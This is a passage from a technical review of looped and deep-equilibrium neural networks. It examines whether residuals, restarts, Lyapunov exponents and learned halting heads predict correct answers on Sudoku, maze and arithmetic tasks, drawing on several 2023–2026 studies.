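The supplement attributes almost all the low alignment scores to runs in which the solver diverged. These runs also had large residuals and low accuracy. The other runs either converged to a fixed point or entered a limit cycle, and both groups had high alignment and good accuracy. A large residual would have flagged the diverging runs too, but it would also have flagged the cycling runs, which were usually right. Avoiding these false alarms is the main advantage of alignment over the residual in this experiment.

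The experiment provides much less evidence about runs that settle at competing fixed points, as in the tanh(2z) example. Restarts can reveal these cases, because the two end states in that example have a cosine similarity of −1. But the right run and the wrong run would get the same poor score. Disagreement between runs therefore shows that the question is risky, but choosing an answer requires another signal, such as the residual.

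### Right answers without a fixed point

A small residual was not necessary for a right answer. Anil and colleagues trained one maze DEQ with phantom gradients, an approximation to the exact training gradient that takes less compute. On 9 × 9 mazes, its residual averaged 11.83 when the solver stopped, but its alignment was 0.96 and its accuracy was 99.96%. A second DEQ, trained with implicit differentiation, had a residual of 1.4 and an accuracy of 99.99%. These residuals are not divided by the size of the state, so 11.83 may be a fairly small change relative to the state.

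On unfamiliar 25 × 25 mazes, the residuals of the two networks fell to 0.016 and 0.011. This drop mostly reflects the solver's higher step limit, which was 400 on the large mazes and 40 on the small ones, so it doesn't show that the networks settled better on harder mazes. Residuals from different inputs are comparable only if the solver runs for the same number of steps on each.

Another maze network solved mazes accurately without reaching a fixed point. The researchers ran it with plain iteration and with Broyden's method, and the two solvers ended in different limit cycles. Accuracy was 99.98% with plain iteration and 99.97% with Broyden's method. In individual mazes examined more closely, the state moved within such cycles by about 0.5% to 1.5% of its length, evidently too little to change the decoded path.

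In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) examined these end states more systematically. They compared PI-Net, a maze network from Anil and colleagues trained with mixed starts and varying budgets, with DT-Net, a looped network from an earlier project. Both were trained on 9 × 9 mazes. They ran each network for 3,400 iterations on 100 mazes of each size, then classified the shape traced by the last 400 or so states. A single cluster of points indicates a fixed point, and two clusters indicate that the run alternates between two states.

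PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze. DT-Net alternated between two states on 79 of the 9 × 9 mazes and on at least 88 of the 100 at each larger size, and reached no fixed points beyond 9 × 9. Yet DT-Net solved every test maze, up to 99 × 99, while PI-Net got some of the larger ones wrong, including at 69 × 69, despite converging on all of them.

Knutson and colleagues report no correlation between limiting behaviour and accuracy. Their data could hardly have shown one within a single network, because PI-Net always converged and DT-Net was always right. The comparison does show that a fixed point was neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct path. It also reveals a problem with stopping a run only when the residual approaches zero. If the run alternates between two states, the residual stays equal to the distance between them, so the run never stops, however stable the answer is.

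Labovich is stricter and counts only a correct fixed point as success, arguing that nothing else guarantees safety over any number of iterations. This is too strict, because an exact cycle is just as safe to run longer if every state in it decodes to the right answer. The harder problem is telling such a cycle from a slow drift after a limited number of steps.

PI-Net's errors may also come partly from its solver. Broyden's method stores information from past steps, and with the original code's storage limit of 40, PI-Net failed every 49 × 49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000 and got strong accuracy from the same weights. A DEQ can therefore perform badly because of its solver rather than the network's fixed points.

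### Attacked and unfamiliar inputs

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023), an adversarial attack reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a DEQ with standard training from 92.53% to 0%. Adversarial attacks are small changes to an input chosen to cause an error. Researchers had expected DEQs to resist them because a small disturbance should fade if the fixed point attracts nearby states.

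An attractor corrects changes to the hidden state while the input stays the same, but this correction does not extend to attacks, which change the input. The input is part of every update, so changing it moves the fixed point. The network can then converge perfectly to the new point and give the wrong answer.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. Yang and colleagues found that this can damage convergence. In one DEQ trained this way with eight solver steps, the relative residual never fell below 0.75. Training with 18 steps restored convergence, and so did computing the gradient differently, which lowered the residual to 0.04 in eight steps.

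Convergence made no visible difference on unaltered images, where accuracy was 78.24% for the network that failed to converge and 78.03% for the one with the residual of 0.04. But under an attack that only queries the network's outputs, accuracy was 5.95% for the first network and 45.34% for the second. A standard gradient-based attack did not expose this weakness, leaving the first network's accuracy at about 80%, because the formula for the network's gradient is exact only at a fixed point.

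Some networks that settle into a steady state before answering resist attacks better than ordinary networks. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer et al., 2024) tested image classifiers of this kind, with feedback between layers. Across four attacks on CIFAR-10, they had a mean robustness score of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for an ordinary convolutional network and about 0.6 for adversarially trained ones. But they also differ from the ordinary network in architecture and training method, so the gain may not come from settling.

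None of these experiments tests whether the residual or the number of solver steps can identify an attacked or unfamiliar input. Such a test would need to run one network on familiar and unfamiliar inputs with the same solver budget, then measure how well the signal separates them, using a score such as AUROC. Direct tests are scarce, though papers often mention as background the idea that solver effort tracks difficulty. For example, *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the number of iterations depends on both the contraction rate and the difficulty of the input.

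The closest test is a small one in *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization* (Singh, 2026). Singh trained DEQs to decide whether one point in a network of links can be reached from another, and measured difficulty by the true number of links between them. The correlation between this distance and the number of solver steps was 0.009. This is weak evidence against step counts in general, because 99.9% of the runs reached the solver's step limit, so the count could hardly vary.

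The same study shows that a fixed point can contribute nothing to the answer. The solver's final state was almost exactly its starting state, and skipping the solver left accuracy on this task unchanged. When Singh retrained the network with noisy starts, each run ended at its own noisy start, and the decoder learned not to use the hidden state. Restarts of that network would give very different states but nearly always the same answer, which was right about 62% of the time on a yes-or-no task. Comparing only the answers would suggest high confidence, whereas an alignment score would reveal that the solver had done nothing.

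### The cost of restarts, and agreement on wrong answers

Reading the residual takes almost no computation, but each restart is another full run. Ten restarts plus the original run take about eleven times as much computation as a single answer if every run takes equally long. Running them in parallel saves time but not computation. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) shows how long repeated solving can take. Its method certifies a prediction by classifying thousands of noisy copies of an image, and with a typical DEQ this took up to 88.33 seconds for one ImageNet image.

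Gao and colleagues made the procedure up to seven times faster by starting each copy from the previous copy's fixed point. This speedup depends on path independence. If the solver returned its starting state, as in Singh's network, every later prediction would repeat the first. They therefore solve a small sample again from the standard start and count how often the predicted class changes, which amounts to a restart test on the answers.

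Restarting can't detect an error if every restart reaches the same wrong answer, as happens when a network's only fixed point is wrong. Training on varied starts pushes ordinary networks towards the same kind of agreement. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for this training: to explore more basins and to make predictions agree across restarts. As predictions agree more, restarts reveal less about whether they are correct.

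DT-Net's behaviour on mazes with loops shows that a network can be consistently wrong. It had trained only on mazes without loops, which can be solved by dead-end filling, a simple method that blocks off every corridor that leads nowhere until only the solution remains. A loop has no dead end, so the method leaves it in place. On 143,000 mazes of various kinds, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when that method was wrong. Its accuracy fell sharply when the mazes contained loops, and running it beyond 30 iterations made no difference. The errors came from the procedure it had learned, so a new starting state would probably not fix them. Adding even a small share of loops to the training mazes improved accuracy greatly.

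*C-voting* (Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues, 2026) tests restarts more directly by running a small looped network from many random states and keeping the answer with the highest average probability. With 32 starts on Sudoku-Extreme, the network's confidence in wrong answers varied widely, so the vote could use those differences to choose among answers. On Maze-Hard, its confidence in wrong answers barely depended on the start, and voting helped less. Some answers marked wrong may have been valid shortest paths missing from the answer key. In the other cases, the network was confidently wrong wherever it started, and more restarts would only have made its answers look more reliable.

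## Training experiments that link convergence to correct answers

Restarts can't reveal an error when a network settles on the same wrong answer from every starting point. Training might help by making wrong answers unstable, so that the network settles only when it is right. Two studies from 2026 examined how changes to training affect the link between settling and being right.

### Training a network on its own predictions

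*Flow Reasoning Models* starts from a network that turns random noise into a solved puzzle. It represents a Sudoku solution as a table with one row per cell and one column per digit, with a 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others. Training mixes this table with noise:

x(t) = (1 − t) × noise + t × solution

The mixture goes from pure noise at t = 0 to the solution at t = 1. The network receives x(t), t and the puzzle's given digits, and predicts the probability of each digit in each cell. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is low when the true digits get high probabilities. To solve a new puzzle, the network starts from pure noise and moves it step by step towards its latest prediction. This method solved only 13.1% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, averaged over three training runs.

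Self-conditioning gives the network its previous prediction as an extra input. If x and t stay fixed while the predictions are fed back, the network becomes a loop whose state is the table of predicted probabilities. A fixed point of this loop is a prediction that the network returns unchanged when given it as input. Self-conditioning raised the mean solve rate to 32.6%.

Conventional training runs this loop only briefly. The network makes one prediction with the extra input left blank, and about half the time it receives that prediction in a second pass, where the loss is applied. The first prediction is also easier than usual because x(t) contains part of the true solution. On a new puzzle, the true solution isn't available to mix in, and each prediction depends on many earlier ones. The network therefore receives predictions unlike those in training, including grids with high confidence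 in wrong values for a few cells. If it relies on such a grid, it repeats the errors and settles on them.

Fixed-Point Forcing is the paper's remedy. For each training example that uses it, the procedure is:

1. Choose a random time t for the loss and a random earlier time to start from.
2. Run the network from the earlier time to t as it would run on a new puzzle, feeding each prediction back.
3. Keep the last prediction as a fixed input, so that the training signal does not pass back through the run.
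4. Make the usual mixture x(t) of noise and true solution, and have the network predict the solution from x(t) and the saved prediction.
5. Apply the usual loss and update the weights.

The architecture and loss stayed the same, and only the extra input differed. The mean solve rate on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 32.6% to 99.2%.

The researchers measured convergence with a residual, defined as a symmetric version of the KL divergence between successive predictions, averaged over the cells. Under conventional training, the residual shrank as the network ran longer, while the cross-entropy against the true solution grew. The network's confidence in wrong grids was increasing. The residual's AUROC was 0.50. With Fixed-Point Forcing, the cross-entropy fell as the solve rate rose, and the residual's AUROC was 1.00.

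This is good evidence that training can determine whether convergence indicates a correct answer. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the new inputs, because Fixed-Point Forcing starts with the finished self-conditioned network and trains it for another 100,000 steps, as many as the first stage took. A control that continued conventional training for the same number of steps would separate the effect of the new inputs from that of the extra training. The mismatch also seems to matter mainly on hard puzzles, since self-conditioning alone solved about 99% of an easier Sudoku set.

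### How many errors lie behind the perfect score

The solve rates come from 1,000 test puzzles, so a network that solves 99.2% of them gets about eight wrong. The paper doesn't report how many wrong cases went into the AUROC. If the AUROC calculation used only final answers, the score of 1.00 is based on roughly eight wrong ones.

Eight cases are too few to rule out confident errors. If 30% of the network's wrong answers came from runs that had settled, a random sample of eight wrong answers would still include none of these about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06).

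The paper also does not specify whether the AUROC pools states from different depths, which could inflate it. Suppose 100 runs each contribute an early state and a final state. All the early states are wrong and have larger residuals than any final state. Of the final states, 99 are right, and the residual does not help identify the wrong one. The residual then separates 100 of the 101 wrong states from all the right ones, so the AUROC is about 0.995, which rounds to 1.00, even though the residual is useless for judging final answers.

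The score of 0.50 under conventional training is evidence against this explanation. A third of that network's final answers were right, so the same kind of pooling would have given a score of about 0.80, unless the wrong final states had settled more tightly than the right ones. The contrast between the two networks is therefore probably real, but the 1.00 is not reliable to two decimal places.

The practical gain is also smaller than the AUROC suggests. The conventionally trained network got two thirds of its puzzles wrong, so a confidence signal would have been most useful there, but its residual carried no information about which answers were wrong. Once the residual became informative, only about 0.8% of answers were wrong.

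### Random starts, noise and four kinds of landscape

Huang and colleagues changed the training of a TRM-style network, which normally begins every run from the same state. They drew each initial state at random, and they added noise to every update:

z(k+1) = z(k) + 0.95 × (f(z(k); x) − z(k)) + 0.01 × ε(k)

The factor 0.95 damps the update, and the fresh random noise ε(k) can push a run away from a weak attractor before it gets trapped.

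With the usual 16 iterations, the random starts raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 84.8% to 86.0%, and the noise raised it to 86.4%. The gains on Maze-Unique were much larger, from 44.9% to 68.6% with the random starts and then to 82.2% with the noise. But Huang and colleagues had shrunk the maze network because larger ones were so close to perfect accuracy that differences between methods were hard to see.

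A smaller experiment in the same study tested where to apply the loss. In a run of 16 segments, the residual dropped sharply at first and then changed little. Applying the loss to all 16 segments gave 47.1% accuracy on Sudoku, compared with 51.8% for the last segment alone and 57.5% for segments 12 to 16. Training on early, unsettled states evidently reduced accuracy, while training on several late states helped.

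Huang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attractor landscape to explain when extra computation helps, and illustrate them with Sudoku runs from 512 random starts. The last column of this table adds what a small residual would mean in each case.

| Attractors for the puzzle | Effect of more iterations | Effect of more restarts | Likely answer when the residual is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | None | None | Wrong |
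| Right and wrong ones | Helps runs already in a right basin | Gives more chances to enter a right basin | Right or wrong |
| A right one that few starts reach | Helps runs that enter its basin | Gives more chances to enter its basin | Usually right |
| A right one that most starts reach | Brings runs closer to the solution | Helps a little | Right |

A single run doesn't show which landscape a puzzle has. Even when all restarts agree, the landscape could be the one in the first row or the last. The residual can be trusted only if training has made the landscapes in the first two rows rare.

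More computation helped the retrained network. Running it for 64 iterations instead of 16 raised accuracy on Sudoku from 86.4% to 93.0%, and adding 128 restarts raised it to 99.8%. On mazes, the same two changes raised accuracy from 82.2% to 88.9% and then to 93.0%. The largest setting uses 8,192 iterations per puzzle, 512 times the original 16.

The 99.8% figure should be treated with some caution. Huang and colleagues report 97.9% on a random subset of 2,048 Sudokus, with the same number of iterations and restarts. That is about 43 errors, compared with about four at 99.8% accuracy. Chance can't explain the gap, but a different rule for combining the restarts might. *Flow Reasoning Models* reports a peak accuracy of 98.7% for the network.

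### Average residuals and choices on single puzzles

Huang and colleagues plot accuracy against the residual and find that accuracy rises as the residual falls. Each point averages both quantities over puzzles at one computing budget. The plot is evidence that running the network longer tends to reduce the residual and improve accuracy, but these averages can't show whether the individual answers with small residuals are the correct ones.

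Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that every run has a residual of 1 after 16 iterations, with 86% of answers right, and a residual of 0.1 after 64 iterations, with 93% right. Plotting accuracy against residual would show a perfect relationship. But at either budget, right and wrong answers would have the same residual, so it would not help a user judge whether a particular answer was right.

Huang and colleagues compared the most converged restart with a majority vote, which is a better test because every run has the same puzzle and the same number of iterations. On Sudoku, the vote did better for the unmodified TRM baseline. When the model was trained with random starts, and especially when noise was added too, the most converged run matched or beat the vote for the same number of restarts and reached a higher maximum.

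Choosing the run with the smallest residual can be less accurate than taking a vote among runs. Suppose that one start in ten leads to a wrong attractor whose residual is the smallest of all, and that the other nine lead to the right answer. A vote among many runs is almost always right. Choosing the smallest residual fails whenever any run lands in the wrong attractor, so extra restarts make it worse. It fails 10% of the time with one run, 65% with ten and almost always with 128.

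Choosing the run with the smallest residual can also be more accurate than voting, particularly with few restarts. If one of three runs has settled on the right grid while the other two are still moving and show different wrong grids, the vote has no majority, but the settled run has the smallest residual and is chosen correctly.

The comparison put the baseline, TRM, at some disadvantage because it was tested with random restarts after training from a single initial state. Huang and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on the initial state. On Sudoku, this measure was 3.58% for TRM and 0.13% after the full new training. On mazes, it fell from 28.60% to 1.33%. Part of the change in the residual's usefulness may therefore come from the network learning to handle random starts.

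This test supports using the residual to choose between answers to one puzzle. But if all the attractors are wrong, the rule still picks the run with the smallest residual. Deciding whether to trust the chosen answer would need a threshold that works across puzzles, and the study reports neither an AUROC nor the accuracy above a threshold.

### Stopping when the state settles

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* describes FPRM, a network that halts on convergence. It stops when the relative residual, which is the largest change in any entry of the state divided by the largest entry, falls below a threshold of 0.1. If the residual stops improving for several iterations, FPRM takes smaller steps. These can damp an oscillation around a fixed point, but they don't lower the residual by themselves.

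A threshold of 0.1 is loose, which fits Daulbaev and colleagues' finding that FPRM never stopped at an actual fixed point on their 1,000 Sudokus. FPRM also stops and returns an answer without meeting the threshold if the step size becomes too small or it reaches an iteration limit.

The paper's main evidence for this rule is that accuracy and the residual level off at about the same depth, and that both level off later on harder puzzles. This makes convergence a sensible point to stop. But these are again averages over groups of puzzles, and they show when more computation stops helping but not which answers are correct.

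Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, checked this on individual puzzles by counting how many runs halted within a limit and how many of those gave wrong answers, for both FPRM and their own network, QRR. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Network and task | Puzzles solved | Runs that halted | Halted runs that were wrong | Share of all errors in runs that never halted |
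|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPRM, Sudoku-Extreme | 91.1% | 100% | 8.9% | 0% |
| QRR, Sudoku-Extreme | 97.9% | 98.0% | 0.1% | About 95% |
| FPRM, Maze-Unique | 94.7% | 96.4% | 1.8% | About two thirds |
| QRR, Maze-Unique | 97.0% | 98.0% | 1.5% | About half |

On Sudoku, halting was useless as a confidence signal for FPRM, because every run halted but only 91.1% gave correct answers. For QRR it was an excellent signal, because nearly all the errors came from the 2% of runs that never halted. On mazes, however, only 15 of QRR's 30 errors came from runs that never halted.

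QRR defines settling differently from FPRM. It represents each token's state (here, a token is a cell of the puzzle) as a list of points in the plane. Rotating all of a token's points by the same angle never changes the answer, and the residual excludes such rotations. The state can therefore keep rotating after the part that determines the answer has settled. QRR also uses momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of the last one.

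Park and Rusch trained variants of QRR on Sudoku to see which parts mattered:

- **Without momentum**, it solved 87.8% of the puzzles and halted on 79.6%, and only 0.1% of the halted runs were wrong. About 8% of all the puzzles had right answers in runs that never halted.
- **With one rotation angle shared by all tokens**, it solved 91.3% of the puzzles but never halted.
- **With FPRM's layers and momentum**, it solved 77.0% of the puzzles and always halted, so 23.0% of the halted runs were wrong.

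The Fixed-Point Forcing experiment leaves open whether convergence becomes informative only when a network gets nearly everything right. The variant without momentum was less accurate than FPRM, yet its halts were far more reliable, so convergence can be informative in a network that still makes many mistakes.

Part of QRR's advantage may come from its stopping rule. QRR stops only after its residual has stayed below a threshold calibrated for each task for a set number of steps, whereas FPRM stops as soon as its residual falls below 0.1. A stricter rule might have kept FPRM from stopping on some wrong answers. Such a rule would still miss errors in some networks, since the wrong Sudoku state in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* had a relative residual of about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

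### Residuals compared with learned halting heads

Huang and colleagues' network keeps TRM's halting head, which learns directly from correctness labels. The labels affect the residual only indirectly, by changing how the state moves.

On the subset of 2,048 Sudokus, the head saved a great deal of computation:

| Iteration limit | Average iterations with the head | Accuracy without the head | Accuracy with the head |
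|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.4 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| 64 | 10.9 | 90.9% | 90.1% |
| 256 | 23.8 | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| 1,024 | 58.7 | 96.1% | 95.3% |

The study doesn't report how many of the halted answers were wrong, but the averages give some idea. Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 added an average of 34.9 iterations per puzzle. Each unfinished run could use up to 768 more, so on average about 4.5% of the puzzles were still running at any point in that range. At the higher limit, 4.7% of the answers were wrong, so many of the errors could be in runs that the head never stopped. Some of the errors were probably false halts, because running every puzzle to the limit solved a further 0.8%.

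A head reads the hidden state, so it could in principle learn to recognise a settled grid that breaks a rule, even when that grid's residual is as small as a correct one's and therefore can't distinguish the two. But the head has to learn this from training examples, and what it learns may not carry over to different examples.

In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, networks had to apply a sequence of rearrangements to five objects and report the final order. They trained on sequences of up to 32 rearrangements and were tested on sequences of 128. A TRM with an added convolution layer got 91.4% right when it ran for its full budget, but 65.3% when its halting head decided when to stop. FPRM, which used its residual to decide when to stop, got 98.1%. On a second version of the task, which allows more kinds of rearrangement, using the halting head lowered the TRM's accuracy by only one percentage point,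 but in most training runs the head had not learned to stop early.

The 26-point drop comes from the head stopping too early, since the network was otherwise the same. The comparison with FPRM is less controlled because the two networks have different layers. Neither study directly compares the errors of a residual rule and a trained head on the same network.

The head also affects what the network learns. When Huang and colleagues used it to end training runs early, accuracy on Sudoku rose from 75.4% to 84.8%. When they ended each training run as soon as the answer matched the answer key, accuracy fell to 13.6%, and the network's runs shrank to almost one iteration. A comparison of the two signals would therefore have to keep the training the same and change only the stopping rule.

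### Puzzles with one correct answer

These studies use Sudokus and mazes to test whether convergence is linked to correctness. Each puzzle has a single correct answer, and a short program can check a proposed one in a fraction of a second. This makes correctness easy to measure, but it also means that a residual isn't needed to check these answers. The results matter mainly if they carry over to questions whose answers are hard to check. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* lists the lack of natural-language tests among its limitations.

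All the training methods in this section also depend on known solutions. Fixed-Point Forcing makes wrong states unstable by repeatedly training the network on its own mistakes, paired with the correct grid. For questions without known answers, it would have no target for correcting those mistakes.

Even within Sudoku, the link between convergence and correct answers may not extend beyond the kind of puzzle used in training. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* reports that HRM's correct answers stay stable on hard Sudokus, but that on puzzles with just one row or one cell missing, its answer stayed stable only about 75% of the time.

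Tasks with several correct answers pose a further problem. On Maze-Hard, the loss penalised every valid path except the one in the answer key, so training worked against correct attractors. Models trained on these mazes did no better, or slightly worse, with more iterations, and Huang and colleagues found that random starts and noise could do harm. Most questions people ask a language model have many acceptable answers, so they are more like Maze-Hard than Maze-Unique.

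## Comparisons across many trained looped networks

The training experiments compared a few networks at a time. Two other studies from 2026 trained many more and tested what convergence predicts about a network as a whole. Viakhirev and colleagues mainly tested whether networks keep their answers when they run for longer, and found that convergence predicted this well. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks with perfect scores on familiar inputs also solve longer ones, which convergence predicted poorly.

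### Settling, marginal and drifting networks

Viakhirev and colleagues classify networks by their largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, the average rate at which nearby states separate as the network runs. Each update multiplies a small distance between two states by e^λ on average. With λ = −0.06 the factor is about 0.94, so the distance halves roughly every 12 updates. With λ = 0.10 the factor is about 1.11, so it doubles roughly every 7. They call a network settling if its exponent is below −0.05, drifting if it is above 0.05, and marginal in between.

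The exponent and the residual can lead to different conclusions about convergence. If an update returns every state unchanged, the residual is always zero, but nearby states never get closer together, so the exponent is 0 and the network counts as marginal. One trained design did almost exactly this and solved none of the harder Sudokus. Conversely, a network that alternates stably between two states has a negative exponent but never reaches a fixed point. Viakhirev and colleagues found no such cycles in their networks.

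Their three main tasks keep the input the same size and vary how many rounds of reasoning it needs:

- In Sudoku, between 20% and 70% of the cells are blank. Training stopped at 50%.
- In reachability, the network marks which of 16 linked points it is possible to reach from a starting point. The farthest is 2 to 12 links away, and training used distances of 2 and 3.
- In addition, the network adds two 32-bit numbers. The longest run of carried digits is 2 to 28 columns, and training used runs of 2 and 4.

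The researchers trained the networks with 16 updates, on 800 examples per difficulty level, and tested them with up to 128 updates. Many of the harder Sudokus have several solutions, so any valid completion counts as correct.

### What happens with more updates

The main comparison uses an earlier batch of runs with a partly different mix of tasks. Of the 164 networks in it that had learned their training task, 17 were settling, 129 marginal and 18 drifting. None of the 17 settling networks lost more than 0.004 in accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) when run for longer. But 30% of the marginal networks and 22% of the drifting ones lost more than 0.1, and the worst lost 0.98.

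If the settling networks had the same 29% chance of a large loss as the others, the chance of seeing none in 17 would be about 0.3%. That calculation treats the networks as independent, although many share a design and a task. When the researchers allowed for this, they estimated that large losses were 14 percentage points more common outside the settling group, with an interval from 6 to 24. Settling protects an answer because, by the stabilisation result, the answer can't change once the remaining path is shorter than the decision margin.

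Failing to settle is much weaker evidence of a problem, since about 70% of the marginal networks had no large loss. For example, two networks of the same design had nearly identical exponents, slightly above zero. One was trained on addition, and its answer stopped changing within about five updates, while its state kept moving in directions that did not affect the output. The other, trained on prefix sums, fell from 1.00 to 0.65 on its training problems as it ran for longer.

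Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, compared two Sudoku networks on puzzles that both had solved. After TRM first reached a solution, its relative step size fell to 3% within five updates, then rose again to 10%. Thirty-six updates after first reaching its solutions, it had lost 19.7% of them. The other network learns how much of each update to accept. Its step size settled to 0.3%, and it lost no solutions. This fits the pattern, but it also shows that a network can slow down briefly and still lose a correct answer. Because the comparison includes only solved puzzles, it can't show how often a settled answer is wrong.

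The evidence that settling networks gain accuracy from extra updates is weaker. On the first Sudoku difficulty level beyond its training, Viakhirev and colleagues' own design scored 0.19 after 16 updates and 0.34 at its best depth. But across the 164 networks, the advantage of settling networks was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for some networks sharing designs and tasks. They also trained addition networks with only 8 updates and tested them on sums that need 16 rounds of carrying. In a first batch of five, one network scored 0.88. Across 25, only one scored above 0.5, so the researchers do not claim that extra updates improved accuracy on these sums.

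*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that a trained looped attention block can have a finite range of depths in which more computation helps.

### A training term that makes networks settle

Viakhirev and colleagues train their design with a fixed-point term that penalises the size of the last update. To test the term's effect, they removed it from their own design and added it to a generic looped network. In this table, accuracy is for the first unseen difficulty level at the best number of updates, and accuracy loss is the largest drop from peak accuracy by 128 updates at any level.

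| Task and design | Fixed-point term | Accuracy on harder problems | Largest loss from running longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, own design | Yes | 0.34 | 0 |
| Sudoku, own design | No | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Reachability, own design | Yes | 0.92 | 0 |
| Reachability, own design | No | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Addition, generic loop | Yes | 0.88 | 0 |
| Addition, generic loop | No | 0.12 | 0.91 |

On Sudoku, removing the term changed the exponent from −0.06 to 0.10 and eliminated nearly all the accuracy on harder puzzles. On reachability, the network without the term was slightly more accurate at its peak, but its answers didn't stay stable afterward. A network that doesn't settle can therefore be more accurate than one that does, if it is stopped in time.

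The researchers also tried penalising changes in the decoded answer but not in the hidden state. On Sudoku, the hidden state never settled and the network solved none of the harder puzzles. On reachability, accuracy on harder problems peaked between 0.91 and 0.95, but at the worst difficulty level the network lost almost all its accuracy by 128 updates. Of the two penalties, only the one on hidden-state movement kept the answer from changing later.

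The term had mixed effects on accuracy in other designs. The researchers added it to their versions of FPRM and the Universal Transformer, an early looped transformer. On addition and reachability, the exponent was positive in every run without the term and negative in every run with it. On addition, the largest loss fell from 0.80 to 0.14 for FPRM and from 0.59 to 0.17 for the Universal Transformer. But accuracy on harder sums rose from 0.28 to 0.49 for FPRM and fell from 0.72 to 0.54 for the Universal Transformer. On reachability, both designs did worse on their training problems with the term.

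These experiments show that the training term affects both settling and answer retention but, as Viakhirev and colleagues acknowledge, not that it works only through settling. Their networks are small and their tasks are synthetic. They also rebuilt the other designs themselves under one training budget, so the scores are not the best those designs can achieve.

### Networks that settle on wrong answers

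Some networks settled firmly and scored 0.00. One was a Sudoku network without the layers that pass information along rows, columns and boxes. Its largest exponent was about −0.17, well inside the settling range, but it failed even on puzzles as easy as those in training. A version of TRM trained on ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, also settled, with an exponent of −0.21, but solved 1.3% of the puzzles.

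Increasing the weight of the fixed-point term produced a subtler failure. At the usual weight of 0.05, the Sudoku design solved about a third of the puzzles at the first unseen difficulty level. At a weight of 1, its exponent fell to between −0.26 and −0.36, and it solved every puzzle at its training difficulties but none of the harder ones. Tests at only the training difficulties would therefore have shown a network that always converged and was always right.

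Stronger contraction did not generally indicate a better network. Across 304 runs, the size of the largest exponent predicted success on harder problems with an AUROC of only 0.39. On constraint-propagation tasks, the 19 networks that succeeded on harder problems had a median exponent of −0.047, so at least ten of them fell in the marginal range, just short of the cut-off for settling.

Viakhirev and colleagues found that the spread of contraction rates was a better predictor. A network's state can settle faster in some directions than in others, so each network has many Lyapunov exponents. They estimated the eight largest and subtracted the smallest of these from the largest. The difference was 0.41 for their successful Sudoku design and at most 0.08 for the networks that settled on wrong answers. They suggest that an iterative procedure needs different directions for different jobs, because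 if the state settles at the same rate in every direction, no part of it can hold information while another part works on that information.

Among settling networks, the spread separated those that solved harder problems from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.872. This is promising, but the spread was the best of many quantities that the researchers measured, and selecting it that way tends to inflate its score. Across all 304 runs, its AUROC was 0.846, no better than the 0.851 for accuracy on the training problems, which is much easier to measure. Successful reachability networks had spreads of only 0.07 to 0.14, so a cut-off chosen on Sudoku would reject many of them.

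### Sixty-four networks with perfect scores

Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped transformers on two tasks, prefix sums and adding one to a binary number, and compared them at equal accuracy on familiar inputs: all 64 were perfect at the lengths used in training. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 1.00. Among networks whose training differed only in the random seed, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.95.

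*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) also reports large differences between training runs. On binary addition with longer inputs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.087 to 0.122 for looped transformers. It was under 0.01 for ordinary transformers, whose accuracy dropped sharply on such inputs.

Measurements taken after convergence did not predict which of the 64 networks would succeed. Skipping one update never changed a correct answer in the 50 networks with enough solved inputs to test. The researchers also compared successive updates by the similarity of their hidden states, attention patterns and responses to small changes. None of these measures had a rank correlation with accuracy on longer inputs stronger than 0.32, positive or negative.

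Zhang and colleagues prove that such measurements can fail. If a run reaches a fixed point after τ updates, every later update starts from that point and returns it, so skipping one changes nothing and any two of them are identical. This holds whatever the network did in the first τ updates, so these measurements give no information about how it found the answer.

In a simple example, two networks start at 0 and have to output their input x, a positive whole number. The first uses f(z; x) = x and reaches the answer in one update. The second uses f(z; x) = min(z + 1, x) and counts up to it. With ten updates, both are right for every x up to 10, and both stay at x once they reach it. Given x = 20, the first is right, but the second has only reached 10. Both networks rest at 5 when x = 5, so no measurement of that resting state could have predicted the difference.

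Real networks only approach a fixed point, so the paper also proves an approximate version of the result, in which the measured differences stay small if the steps are small and the update contracts. In the last third of their runs, the states of all 64 networks changed by less than 1% of their size per update. The researchers did not verify that the updates contract, so they offer the proof as an explanation of their results.

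The proof leaves open whether the time taken to converge is a useful signal, and whether a network that converges is better than one that doesn't. Comparing the 64 networks couldn't answer the second question, because they had all nearly converged.

### Measuring the computation before it converges

Zhang and colleagues instead measure convergence time, the first update after which the decoded answer at a position never changes. They compute it only on solved inputs and examine how it grows with input length. Constant time suggests a shortcut, time proportional to length suggests step-by-step work, and logarithmic growth suggests a parallel method that combines ever larger pieces.

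On harder tasks, the networks received a list of rearrangements of a few objects and had to report the combined result at every position. Networks that learned these tasks worked from left to right at a steady speed, the minimum needed to finish within the number of updates used in training. They advanced one position per update when trained with as many updates as positions, and two when trained with half as many updates.

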